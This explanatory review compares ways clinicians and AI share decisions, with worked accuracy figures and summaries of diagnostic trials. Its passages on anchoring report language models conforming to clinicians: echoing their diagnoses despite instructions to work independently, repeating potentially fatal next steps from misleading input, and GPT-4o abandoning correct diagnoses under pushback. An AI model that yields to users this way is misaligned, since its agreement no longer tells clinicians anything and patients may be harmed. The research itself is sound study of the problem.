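# How clinicians and AI can share a clinical decision, and how to compare the ways by their effect on patients

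## The three ways to share a decision, and the measures needed to compare them

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to read scans, suggest diagnoses and write notes, and a clinician (a doctor, nurse or other licensed professional) usually shares in the resulting decisions. A *collaboration mode* is a fixed arrangement of who assesses the case and in what order, who sees whose answer, and who decides. The main modes are advice-taking, co-authoring and adjudication. The same clinician, using the same software for the same patient, can reach different decisions under different modes.

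### One patient, three modes

Suppose a 61-year-old man with a persistent cough has a chest X-ray that shows a faint shadow near the top of his right lung. The question is whether he needs a CT scan.

In *advice-taking*, the clinician sees the AI's answer and then makes or revises the decision alone. The software draws a box around the shadow and displays a score of 70 out of 100 for suspected cancer. The radiologist looks at the image with the box and the score, which she is free to ignore, then makes her decision and writes and signs the report.

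In *co-authoring*, the AI writes a draft that the clinician edits and signs. The radiologist opens the X-ray and finds a complete draft report that describes an 8 mm nodule and recommends a CT scan. She checks the text against the image, changes what she thinks is wrong and signs. Any text she leaves unchanged goes out under her name, even if she barely read it. Clinicians and AI can write clinic notes, replies to patients and treatment plans the same way.

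In *adjudication*, the clinician and the AI assess the case independently, and any disagreement goes to joint review. The radiologist reads the X-ray without seeing the AI's output and records "no further test". The software, without access to her answer, gives a score of 70. The hospital decided beforehand that scores above 60 count as positive, so the two answers conflict. A second radiologist reviews the image and both answers, orders the scan and signs for that decision. If the score had been 40, the first radiologist's answer would have stood without further review.

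Breast screening services call the joint review *arbitration*. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes how it worked in the GEMINI study. Two people read every mammogram (a breast X-ray) and a third settled their disagreements, all without seeing the AI's output. When they decided not to recall a woman for more tests but the AI flagged her for recall, two or three senior readers looked at the case again and could see the regions the AI had marked.

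The modes differ in more than the order in which the physician and the AI answer. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) lists three forms of AI assistance common in clinical studies: the AI's answer comes first, after the physician's own judgement, or only on request. The second resembles adjudication because the physician commits to an answer before seeing the AI's. But it is still advice-taking, because the same physician then revises that answer alone.

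The usual names can mislead, because "second reader" can describe different arrangements. In *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography*, it means that the radiologist reads first and then checks the AI's results. In *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, a retrospective study of 306,839 mammograms, the AI's answer as second reader counts as a separate vote, and a disagreement with the first radiologist brings in another human.

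In *delegation*, the AI settles some cases alone, or its score determines how many clinicians read each case. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, describes set-ups in which software alone clears the lowest-risk 20% to 70% of mammograms, depending on the study. In some, the software also recalls the women with the highest scores, and no radiologist can reverse the recall. No clinician gives an answer on the cases that the software settles alone, so disagreements can't be detected. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 studies, counts this kind of triage as one of three broad modes. The other two are AI as an assistant or second reader, and "propose-and-verify" work, which is close to co-authoring.

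### Counting right and wrong answers

To compare modes, researchers need a *reference standard*, the best available evidence of the truth about a case, such as a biopsy or years of follow-up. Where neither exists, a panel of experts often decides what counts as correct, and its errors can go unnoticed. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of photographs of the back of the eye, the reference standard included the participating readers' own first labels. A standard built this way may overstate the accuracy of the readers who helped build it.

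An invented example makes the measures concrete. A clinician is right in 80% of cases and an AI system in 85%, and their errors are independent, which means that the clinician is no more likely to go wrong on the cases the AI gets wrong than on any others. Multiplication then gives four groups:

- both are right in 68% of cases (0.80 × 0.85);
- only the AI is right in 17% (0.20 × 0.85);
- only the clinician is right in 12% (0.80 × 0.15);
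- neither is right in 3% (0.20 × 0.15).

The table applies these shares to 200 patients, half of whom have the disease. "Positive" means the clinician or the AI classifies the patient as having the disease.

| Answers | 100 patients with the disease | 100 patients without it | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 68 | 3 | 71 |
| Only the AI positive | 17 | 12 | 29 |
| Only the clinician positive | 12 | 17 | 29 |
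| Both negative | 3 | 68 | 71 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the disease who get a positive answer. For the AI it is (68 + 17) / 100, or 85%. *Specificity* is the share of patients without the disease who get a negative answer. For the AI it is (17 + 68) / 100, also 85%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of positive answers that are correct. The AI gives 100 positive answers, and 85 of those patients have the disease, so the value is 85%. The *recall rate*, a screening term, is the share of screened patients whom the programme calls back for more tests. If the AI alone decided, the recall rate would be 100 out of 200, or 50%.

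The last two measures depend heavily on how common the disease is. If the same AI screens 10,000 women, of whom 100 have cancer, it still finds 85 of the cancers but also flags 1,485 healthy women. The recall rate is 15.7%, and the positive predictive value falls from 85% to about 5%. A reader who called all 10,000 women healthy would be right 99% of the time but find no cancers, so the percentage of correct answers alone is a poor measure for screening.

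*Cohen's kappa* measures how much two readers agree beyond chance. It is calculated as κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. In the table, the clinician and the AI agree on 142 of 200 patients, or 71%. Each calls half the patients positive, so they would be expected to agree on half the patients by chance, and kappa is (0.71 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.42. Kappa does not measure whether the readers are correct, and the 142 agreements include 6 in which both are wrong.

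Every performance figure for the AI also depends on its *operating point*, the score above which its output counts as positive. If the hospital in the X-ray example lowered the operating point from 60 to 30, the software would miss fewer cancers but raise more false alarms. The best setting depends on the mode and the people using it. The fundus study suggests a high-sensitivity AI for readers who seldom call a case positive, and a more specific one where false alarms are the bigger concern. Deciding how many false alarms to accept for each extra cancer found is a value judgement. Net benefit makes that judgement explicit by weighting the two kinds of error.

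### Complementarity

A clinician and an AI show *complementarity* when they do better together than either does alone. In the example, that means being right in more than 85% of cases. If the AI's help raised the clinician's accuracy from 80% to 83%, that would be an improvement, which researchers call *augmentation*, but the patients would do better still with the AI alone.

The clinician and the AI give conflicting answers in 29% of cases, and choosing between them can improve accuracy only in those cases. Overall accuracy would be 97% if the choice were always right and 82.5% if it were made by coin toss. To beat the AI alone, the choice has to be right in more than 17 of every 29 conflicts, or about 59%.

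In this example, no rule that uses only the two yes-or-no answers does better than following the AI every time. Some of the set-ups in the breast-screening review recall a woman if either the radiologist or the AI is positive. In the table, that rule finds 97 of the 100 ill patients and raises false alarms on 32 of the 100 healthy ones. Requiring both to be positive finds only 68 and raises 3 false alarms. Either rule gets 165 of the 200 answers right, which is 82.5% again. Doing better takes extra information, such as a fresh look at the image, a fact from the patient's history, or a measure of how sure each party was. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* makes calibration, meaning that confidence tracks accuracy, a condition of complementarity.

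The mode determines who deals with the 29% and whether anyone notices them. In advice-taking, the clinician compares her own view with the AI's and can drop a correct answer as easily as a wrong one. Seeing the AI's answer first may pull her towards it (anchoring), or she may accept it without enough checking (automation bias). In co-authoring, she may never form a separate answer, so in the 12% of cases where only she would have been right, she has to catch the mistake in a fluent draft. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, describes this as a shift from decision-maker to AI reviewer, and cautions that people do not always review consistently. Adjudication reveals every disagreement but does not help in the 3% of cases where both are wrong in the same way.

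In practice, the clinician's and the AI's errors are seldom independent, because some cases, such as a blurred image, are hard for both. If the clinician is still right in 80% of cases and the AI in 85%, but both are wrong in 10% instead of 3%, then only the AI is right in 10%, only the clinician is right in 5%, and even a perfect arbiter is right in only 90%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that in the extreme case, where the human's information and the AI's overlap heavily, people who count the same evidence twice do so much worse that assistance is never the best choice, and either the human or the AI should decide alone.

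The mode may change the overlap. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) sorted real cases into the same four groups for physicians who used a diagnostic agent either serially or concurrently. The concurrent users' answers followed the AI's less closely but were no less accurate. However, the serial users were five specialists, while the concurrent users were three other specialists and three residents, so the difference could come from the physicians rather than the mode.

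### When combinations gain and when they lose

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the usual starting point for the evidence. It is a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results. The team searched three databases for experiments in any field, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, with 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. The team put results from different tasks on one scale using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

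Combinations of humans and AI performed better than humans alone by 0.64 on this scale, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). This second result depended on which of the two was better. When the human was better, the combination outperformed the human by 0.46, and when the AI was better, the combination performed worse than the AI by 0.54.

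Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was right 73% of the time on two tasks. With bird photographs, people alone scored 81% and the combination scored 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the combination scored 69%, worse than the AI alone. Like the people judging hotel reviews, the clinician at 80% is less accurate than the AI at 85%, though the gap is much smaller.

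The individual results varied enormously, so the average is a weak guide to any one use, including a clinical one. More importantly for the choice of mode, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input in over 95% of the systems, so the meta-analysis is almost entirely about advice-taking. For open-ended tasks such as writing, which are closer to co-authoring, the combination scored 0.19 higher than the better of the human or AI alone, but this average comes from only 34 effect sizes and its confidence interval includes zero. The preprint, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), also reports signs of publication bias in the comparison with humans alone, so the 0.64 for that comparison may be too high.

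Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 studies and found that only 10 had told participants in any condition whether their answers were correct. Among studies that showed AI explanations, those with such feedback tended towards a gain (0.30) and those without it towards a loss (−0.31). No study had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain this. Berger and colleagues also note that gains are well documented when researchers combine independent human and AI judgements statistically. UCSF CODEX's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx* describes a clinical example: the combined diagnoses of one clinician and one language model were more accurate than those of either alone. This favours keeping the two answers separate, but the benefit of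 merging them with a formula may not carry over to a tired clinician who has to choose between them.

Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. The preprint *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find, select and code experiments involving generative AI, which produced 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Human-AI combinations outperformed humans alone by an effect size of 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever of the two did better alone. The second figure is based on only 171 effect sizes, and the team ran only small checks on the agents' work.

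The main check within medicine is a 2025 meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 empirical studies of clinicians working with AI. Strong and colleagues summarise it as showing that AI can improve clinicians' performance, that full complementarity is uncommon, and that the effect varies with the mode and the clinician's expertise. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* adds that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than in a sequential hand-off. Timing may matter less with language models. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, diagnostic accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it followed the clinician's, a difference that was not significant. Clinicians with conventional resources scored 75%, and the AI alone scored 90%. Pooling studies does not yet help much here. *Human–large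 language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible studies, and its estimate for diagnostic accuracy rests on two of them, with a confidence interval that runs from a large loss to a very large gain.

In an August 2026 *JAMA* essay, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors concluded from the Vaccaro and Liu reviews that where AI alone is consistently better than clinicians, a clinician who steps in to correct it will probably make care worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports the argument and their caveat that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. It also notes that one author runs an AI health company and another invests in that company and in OpenAI. The conclusion goes further than the experiments support. A clinician who loses accuracy by second-guessing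 an AI answer they can see might still add something by answering without seeing it and having a colleague resolve any disagreement, an arrangement the Vaccaro experiments barely tested. Vaccaro and colleagues also point out that a human may be worth keeping for the rare, very serious errors that average accuracy hides.

Many clinical studies lack a measure needed to compare the three ways. Strong and colleagues found 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, but only 36 also reported how the AI did alone.

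## Advice-taking: the clinician decides after seeing the AI's answer

In advice-taking, the AI produces an output for the case, a display presents it to the clinician, and she can revise her judgment before deciding. Each step affects how often patients get the right answer, even if the AI model stays the same.

The AI can use only the patient information it receives. Software that reads chest X-rays gets the whole image but usually none of what the patient told the doctor. A physician who consults a large language model such as ChatGPT decides which facts to type in. If she forgets to mention a recent trip to West Africa, malaria may not appear among the suggested diagnoses. If she also types in her own suspicion, the AI may simply repeat it.

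The format of the AI's answer affects how much of it the clinician takes in. The answer can be a score, a box on an image, a ranked list or several paragraphs of argument. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed 12 clinicians who worked through complex written cases with AI tools. The clinicians typed in detailed information about the patient, but then scanned the reply for one cue that confirmed what they thought and moved on. They engaged more deeply when they first wrote a note to a specialist and used that note as the prompt. The study is too small to show how common either behaviour is.

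Some clinicians record their own answer before they see the AI's, and can then revise it. Researchers call this arrangement AI-second. In the AI-first arrangement, clinicians see the AI's answer before they have formed one, so they have no initial answer to revise.

### How far advice moves a judgement

The usual measure of how strongly advice pulls on a judgement is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

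Suppose a physician thinks a breathless patient has a 20% chance of having a blood clot in the lung. The AI's estimate is 60%, and she changes hers to 30%. Her weight of advice is (30 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.25, so she moved a quarter of the way towards the AI's estimate. The weight would be 0 if she had kept her original estimate and 1 if she had adopted the AI's.

Whether 0.25 is too low depends on how accurate the clinician's and the AI's estimates are. If neither runs systematically high or low and their errors are independent, the average squared error is smallest when the weight on the AI's estimate equals the clinician's error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. If they are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If the clinician's typical error is twice the AI's, her variance is four times as large and the best weight is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. A weight of 0.25 would be best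 only if the AI's variance were three times hers.

The measure requires an initial estimate, so researchers can't calculate it for a clinician who saw the AI's answer first. It is also undefined when the advice matches the initial estimate, because the denominator is zero. Many clinical answers are diagnoses or actions rather than numbers. For those, researchers can count how often clinicians switch to the AI's answer and how often the switch helps.

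### Useful and harmful corrections

*Under-reliance* is rejecting advice that would have corrected an error. *Over-reliance* is accepting advice that is wrong. In the invented example, the clinician starts at 80%. Only the AI is right in 17% of cases, where its advice is a useful correction, and only the clinician is right in 12%, where its advice would be a harmful one. If she keeps her answer whenever the AI agrees with it, then:

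final accuracy = 0.80 + 0.17 × (share of useful corrections she accepts) − 0.12 × (share of harmful corrections she accepts)

A clinician who accepts half of the useful corrections and a fifth of the harmful ones ends at 0.80 + 0.17 × 0.5 − 0.12 × 0.2, or 86.1%. That is slightly better than the AI's 85%. The table shows other combinations.

| Useful corrections she accepts | Harmful corrections she accepts | Final accuracy |
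|---|---|---|
| None | None | 80.0% |
| 50% | 50% | 82.5% |
| All | All | 85.0% |
| 50% | 20% | 86.1% |
| 90% | 60% | 88.1% |

The clinician in the bottom row is over-reliant by ordinary standards, since she gives up most of her correct answers that the AI disputes. She is still more accurate than the more sceptical colleague in the row above, because she also accepts nearly all the AI's useful corrections. A warning that made her equally sceptical would cut her over-reliance by two-thirds but lower her accuracy by two points, so a study that reports only over-reliance can't show whether patients would be better off.

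These gains also depend on how often the clinician and the AI make the same mistakes. For example, an AI might be right in 85% of cases and a clinician in 80%, with only the AI right in 10% and only the clinician right in 5%. If the clinician accepts half of the AI's useful corrections and a fifth of its harmful ones, the clinician's accuracy rises to 84%, which is still below the AI's.

### Trials of AI-first and AI-second advice

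Early trials gave physicians a chatbot and let them use it as they liked. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 US physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. Half were randomly assigned to use conventional resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and the other half also got ChatGPT running GPT-4. Blinded graders scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

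The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median of 92% over three runs. Goh and colleagues suggested that better prompting might help physicians gain more from it. Scanning for one confirming cue, a habit that Rahdari and colleagues observed, would also keep the gain small. The task may matter too. Rahdari and colleagues describe a later trial with 92 physicians in which GPT-4 raised scores for planning tests and treatment, though physicians using it spent longer on each case and did about as well as GPT-4 alone.

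*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same six cases and scoring scheme as the Goh trial but gave the physicians a fixed procedure. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted each case into a customised version of GPT-4 and could see its diagnoses and next steps before they answered. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians first answered with conventional resources, then pasted in the case and their answers, read the AI's response, and either kept or revised their answers. In both groups, the system could compare the physician's reasoning with its own and critique each diagnosis, and the physicians could ask it questions.

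| Answers | Cases | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| AI-second group, before seeing the AI's answer | 146 | 75% |
| AI-second group, after seeing it | 146 | 82% |
| AI-first group | 108 | 85% |
| AI alone | 30 | 87% |

The abstract's figure of 90% for the AI alone appears to be the median (89.5%) rather than the mean. Both groups scored above the 75% baseline. The AI-first group was 9.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 15) and the AI-second group was 6.8 points higher (4.0 to 9.6).

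The trial's main purpose was to compare the two orders, and the result was inconclusive. The AI-first group scored 3.0 points higher (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but Everett and colleagues had planned for enough cases to detect a difference of 10 points. The difference was clearer for actionable decisions, which they define as the final diagnosis and the next steps. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on these (1.1 to 16). This was one of several secondary comparisons, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone designs a service around it.

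The AI-second group also improved on actionable decisions, by 14.9 points over its own first answers. After physicians saw the AI's answer, their scores rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8% (12 cases). Eleven of those 12 lost one point out of four. The trial can't show whether any of these declines would have harmed a patient.

In each group, at least 95% of the physicians enjoyed using the system, found the collaboration valuable, would use it in their daily work and felt more confident in their diagnoses after seeing its recommendations. But physicians who volunteer for an AI study probably like AI already, and even unbiased satisfaction ratings would be weak evidence that patients benefit.

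### The missing second look

The 75% baseline comes from the AI-second group's own first answers, so some of the 7-point rise to 82% could come from the physicians looking at each case a second time. A physician who rereads a case may notice a laboratory value that she missed. No group in the trial took a second look without AI, so it is unknown how much of the rise came from the AI's advice.

The AI-first group's 10-point advantage has a different weakness, because it comes from comparing different people. Everett and colleagues randomised whole sessions of up to five physicians rather than individuals, and the groups differed in size and in where the physicians worked. Physicians in the AI-second group also knew the AI would help them later, so they might have put less effort into their first answers. However, physicians in the Goh trial who never had access to AI had a median score of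 74% on the same cases, almost the same as the AI-second group's first answers, which is some evidence against reduced effort.

A 2026 rheumatology trial shows how a before-and-after comparison can mislead. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that Johannes Knitza and colleagues randomly assigned 82 physicians in Germany and Norway to diagnose three published cases with or without Prof. Valmed, a language model cleared for medical use in the European Union. Physicians in the Valmed group put the right disease first in 22% of cases before they consulted the software and in 33.3% afterwards, while those who worked without it reached 35.0%. Without the control group, the 11-point rise would have looked like a benefit of the software.

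Physicians who used Prof. Valmed took an average of 94 seconds per case, against 206 seconds for the others. That saving could be useful in a busy clinic if accuracy really is the same. The physicians' average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, well above their accuracy, and exploratory analyses suggested substantial over-reliance and little under-reliance. The software alone also scored 33.3%, so physicians who copied its first suggestion every time would have done as well as the group that used it. The findings come from a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and the test covered only three cases, all of uncommon diseases.

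An earlier rheumatology trial, also co-authored by Knitza, had almost the opposite result. In *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025) found that students with a language model were more accurate than both students without one and the model alone. They also took longer, at 505 seconds per case against 287. The extra time may have gone into checking the model's suggestions, but the two trials differ in too many ways to be sure.

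All of these trials used written cases in which someone had already collected the relevant facts. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) describes a randomised simulation in which the AI made suggestions while physicians were still questioning the patient. Advice at that stage can change which questions the physician asks, and so which facts she has when she decides, an effect that trials with written cases can't detect.

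### When the AI anchors on the clinician

In AI-second work, the AI can anchor on the clinician's answer, much as clinicians are well known to risk anchoring on the AI's answer in AI-first work. In the Everett trial, the physicians pasted their own answers into the system together with the case. The system had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but in the transcripts it often appeared not to.

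To check, Everett and colleagues took 58 encounters from two of the cases, half from each group, and counted how often the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses. It did so in 3% of encounters when the AI had not seen the clinician's answers and in 48% when it had. For next steps, full overlap rose from 24% to 52%. The sample is small, and the team chose this analysis after seeing the transcripts, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference between 3% and 48%.

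This matters because clinicians treat agreement as confirmation, and they can't tell from the screen whether the AI reached its answer independently or copied theirs. In the invented example with independent errors, the clinician and the AI agree in 71% of cases and are both right in 68%, so when they agree, the answer is right 96% of the time. If the AI copies the clinician, they always agree and the answer is right 80% of the time, which is the clinician's accuracy without the AI.

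Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, studied the effect on a larger scale by giving 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to eight language models in 21 configurations. Each configuration analysed every case alone, then with an expert's diagnoses and next steps, and then with misleading reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis. With the expert's input, the share of AI lists that included the correct diagnosis rose by an average of 20.4 percentage points, though some of that gain was copying, because the expert's list contained the answer. The misleading input lowered the share by an average of 5.4 points. GPT-4o's share fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's, with reasoning set to high, did not fall.

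Models also repeated dangerous next steps from the misleading input. Of the steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% at least once in 20 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro on its high setting repeated 11.1%.

Lopez and colleagues then had simulated clinicians argue with the models. GPT-4o switched every time when it was wrong and the clinician argued for the right diagnosis, but it also switched 97% of the time when it was right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one, so its agreement was almost no evidence that the clinician was right. The reasoning versions of GPT-5 gave up a right diagnosis in only about 6% to 7% of cases, but they also accepted a correct argument in only 26% to 28%. Newer models have since replaced most of these, and models differ so much that a hospital would have to test the one it uses.

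For models that easily conform to the clinician's reasoning, Lopez and colleagues recommend that clinicians get the AI's own list before entering any of theirs. The clinician then can't influence the list, but it may influence her unless she has already written down her answer where the AI can't read it.

### When the advice is wrong

Anchoring can happen with any answer that comes first, including a colleague's, whereas automation bias is specific to machines and can happen even when the clinician answers first. A trial that only shows people wrong AI answers before they give their own can't separate the two effects.

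*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The drop was smaller among very experienced readers, from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers made up the suggestions and set the error rate, so these figures can't be used to predict how often readers would go wrong with a real product.

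Errors like these have led to unnecessary treatment. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease consultations, describes a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

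Training in AI does not seem to remove the risk. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned physicians with AI training to receive either error-free recommendations from a language model or ones with deliberate errors. The physicians could choose whether to consult the recommendations. The group that received the errors scored 14 percentage points lower. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants and has graders score the answers without knowing which group they came from.

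Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu replied that this is the ordinary effect of wrong information. A physician who receives a false laboratory result will also do worse, and nobody would call that a bias towards laboratories. The objection is reasonable, because to show that physicians trust machines too much, a trial would need another group that received the same wrong suggestions from a human colleague. The Qazi trial also compared wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so the 14-point difference combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice.

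The reason physicians accept an AI's mistake affects the choice of remedy, though not the result for the patient. If they would believe the same mistake from any credible source, the most direct solution is an AI that makes fewer mistakes. If they check a machine less carefully than they would check a colleague, changing the display or the procedure might help.

### Making clinicians more selective

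Little evidence supports the common suggestion that clinicians should commit to an answer before they see the AI's. The suggestion is plausible, because a written answer gives the clinician something to defend and makes the disagreement visible. In the Everett trial, the AI-second physicians did commit first, but they scored no better overall than the AI-first group and worse on actionable decisions. However, the AI had read their answers, so the trial did not test commitment alongside independent advice. Keeping both answers hidden until both are complete would be a fairer test, and it is also the first step of adjudication.

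Showing uncertainty has somewhat better support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice on three of the cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a colour-coded (traffic-light) numerical rating averaged from three language models of different families. This second group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

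The trial did not test the benchmark figure and the traffic light separately, so either could account for the gain. The gain may also be smaller in practice, because the researchers planted the errors, which gave other models a good chance of spotting them. If all the models share a mistake, the light could stay green, and the clinician might then trust the wrong answer even more. The traffic light could still help in another way, because it avoids probabilistic language, which the clinicians interviewed by Rahdari and colleagues disliked.

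Explanations are less dependable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, concludes that visual or written explanations of an AI's answer do not consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It adds that users defer more when an answer is hard to check. A clinician can check a box around a shadow on an image more quickly than an argument that spans a long medical history.

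Clinicians can also tell the AI that they are unsure. Lopez and colleagues tested this on three models by adding a statement to the clinician's input that began "I am not confident in my reasoning". Misleading input cut the share of GPT-5's lists that included the right diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%, and adding the statement closed that gap without reducing the benefit of good input. A separate safeguard ran each case 20 times and kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. Averaged across the models, this cut the share of potentially fatal suggestions that the AI repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, while keeping 73.1% of the helpful ones. These results all come from simulations, and a hospital would have to pay for the extra runs.

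*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) is a four-arm trial of a remedy aimed at the physician's sense of responsibility. The analysis included 96 licensed physicians, who each diagnosed 10 cases adapted from the Chinese medical licensing examination. They answered first, then saw ChatGPT's diagnosis and reasons, and could revise their answer if the two diagnoses differed. The control group was told nothing about responsibility, the second group was told that the physician was fully responsible, and the third that responsibility was shared equally. The fourth group, called "dynamic", saw a reminder of responsibility when the physician and the AI disagreed.

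Final accuracy was 71.7% with the reminder at disagreement and 59.2% in the control group, a difference of 12.5 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Full responsibility made almost no difference, at 59.6%. Accuracy was lowest with equal responsibility, at 49.6%, though the difference from the control group could be due to chance.

The physicians with the reminder and those with equal responsibility revised their answers about equally often, and more often than the other two groups. Their initial accuracy did not differ significantly, but the reminder group's final accuracy was 22 points higher. Physicians with the reminder must therefore have been much better at choosing which advice to accept. If the result holds up, the reminder had the effect a remedy should have. But the effect is surprisingly large for a short message, and each group had only 24 physicians.

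Liu and Wu also report that the reminder brought physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, with a gap of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.15 in the control group. Because more than a quarter of the diagnoses were wrong, a gap this small probably means that average confidence matched average accuracy, which would not show that physicians felt less sure about the cases they got wrong. The physicians also knew which rule applied to them and faced no real liability. Liu and Wu warn that people may start to ignore a reminder they see every day.

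### Loss of skill

Advice-taking depends on the clinician's ability to judge the case without help. If regular use of AI weakens that ability, the benefit shrinks over time. Suppose the clinician's accuracy in the invented example drops from 80% to 75%, while the AI's stays at 85% and their errors remain independent. If she accepts half of the useful corrections and a fifth of the harmful ones, as before, her final accuracy falls from 86.1% to 83.4%, and patients would do better with the AI alone.

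Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for a loss of skill among doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. AI systems for this work mark possible growths on the live video. The researchers compared the doctors' *adenoma detection rate* in examinations without AI before and after they began using it regularly. This rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. A fall of that size matters because a higher detection rate lowers patients' later risk of bowel cancer and of dying from it.

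The study was observational, so something other than lost skill could explain the fall. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who cautions against concluding that AI alone was responsible. A heavier workload in the later period could also have caused the fall. The same is true if doctors used AI mainly for the patients most likely to have growths, because those examined without it would then have had fewer growths to find. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for some months, then test them all without it on comparable patients.

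However, the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a study of AI-assisted colonoscopy by Okumura and colleagues "a reassuring signal". *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which reports a prospective trial, notes that there is still little evidence on whether doctors gain or lose skill over time with these systems. Colonoscopy is also unusual because the doctor has to spot a growth while it is in view. A physician who diagnoses from notes and test results can look at them again, so a loss of skill there might take a different form or develop at a different speed.

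## Co-authoring: the AI drafts and the clinician edits and signs

In co-authoring, a doctor who skims the draft sends out the AI's version under her name. If the AI only gave advice, she would still have to write down her own decision, even if she skimmed the advice.

### From conversation to signed record

Suppose a woman sees her doctor about a painful knee and mentions on her way out that she has lost weight without trying. An *ambient scribe*, software that records and transcribes the visit, uses a language model to draft a clinic note with the usual sections, such as the history, the examination, and the assessment and plan. The draft covers the knee well but leaves out the weight loss. The doctor reads it that evening, corrects the dose of a painkiller and signs. Two months later a colleague sees the woman for tiredness, finds nothing in the note about her weight, and does not consider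 cancer.

Each step can add or remove an error. Maxim Topaz, an AI researcher at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner that an ambient scribe misses examination findings the clinician notices but does not say aloud, because it works from sound. A system that drafts discharge summaries works from the patient's record, so a mistake in the record can end up in the summary.

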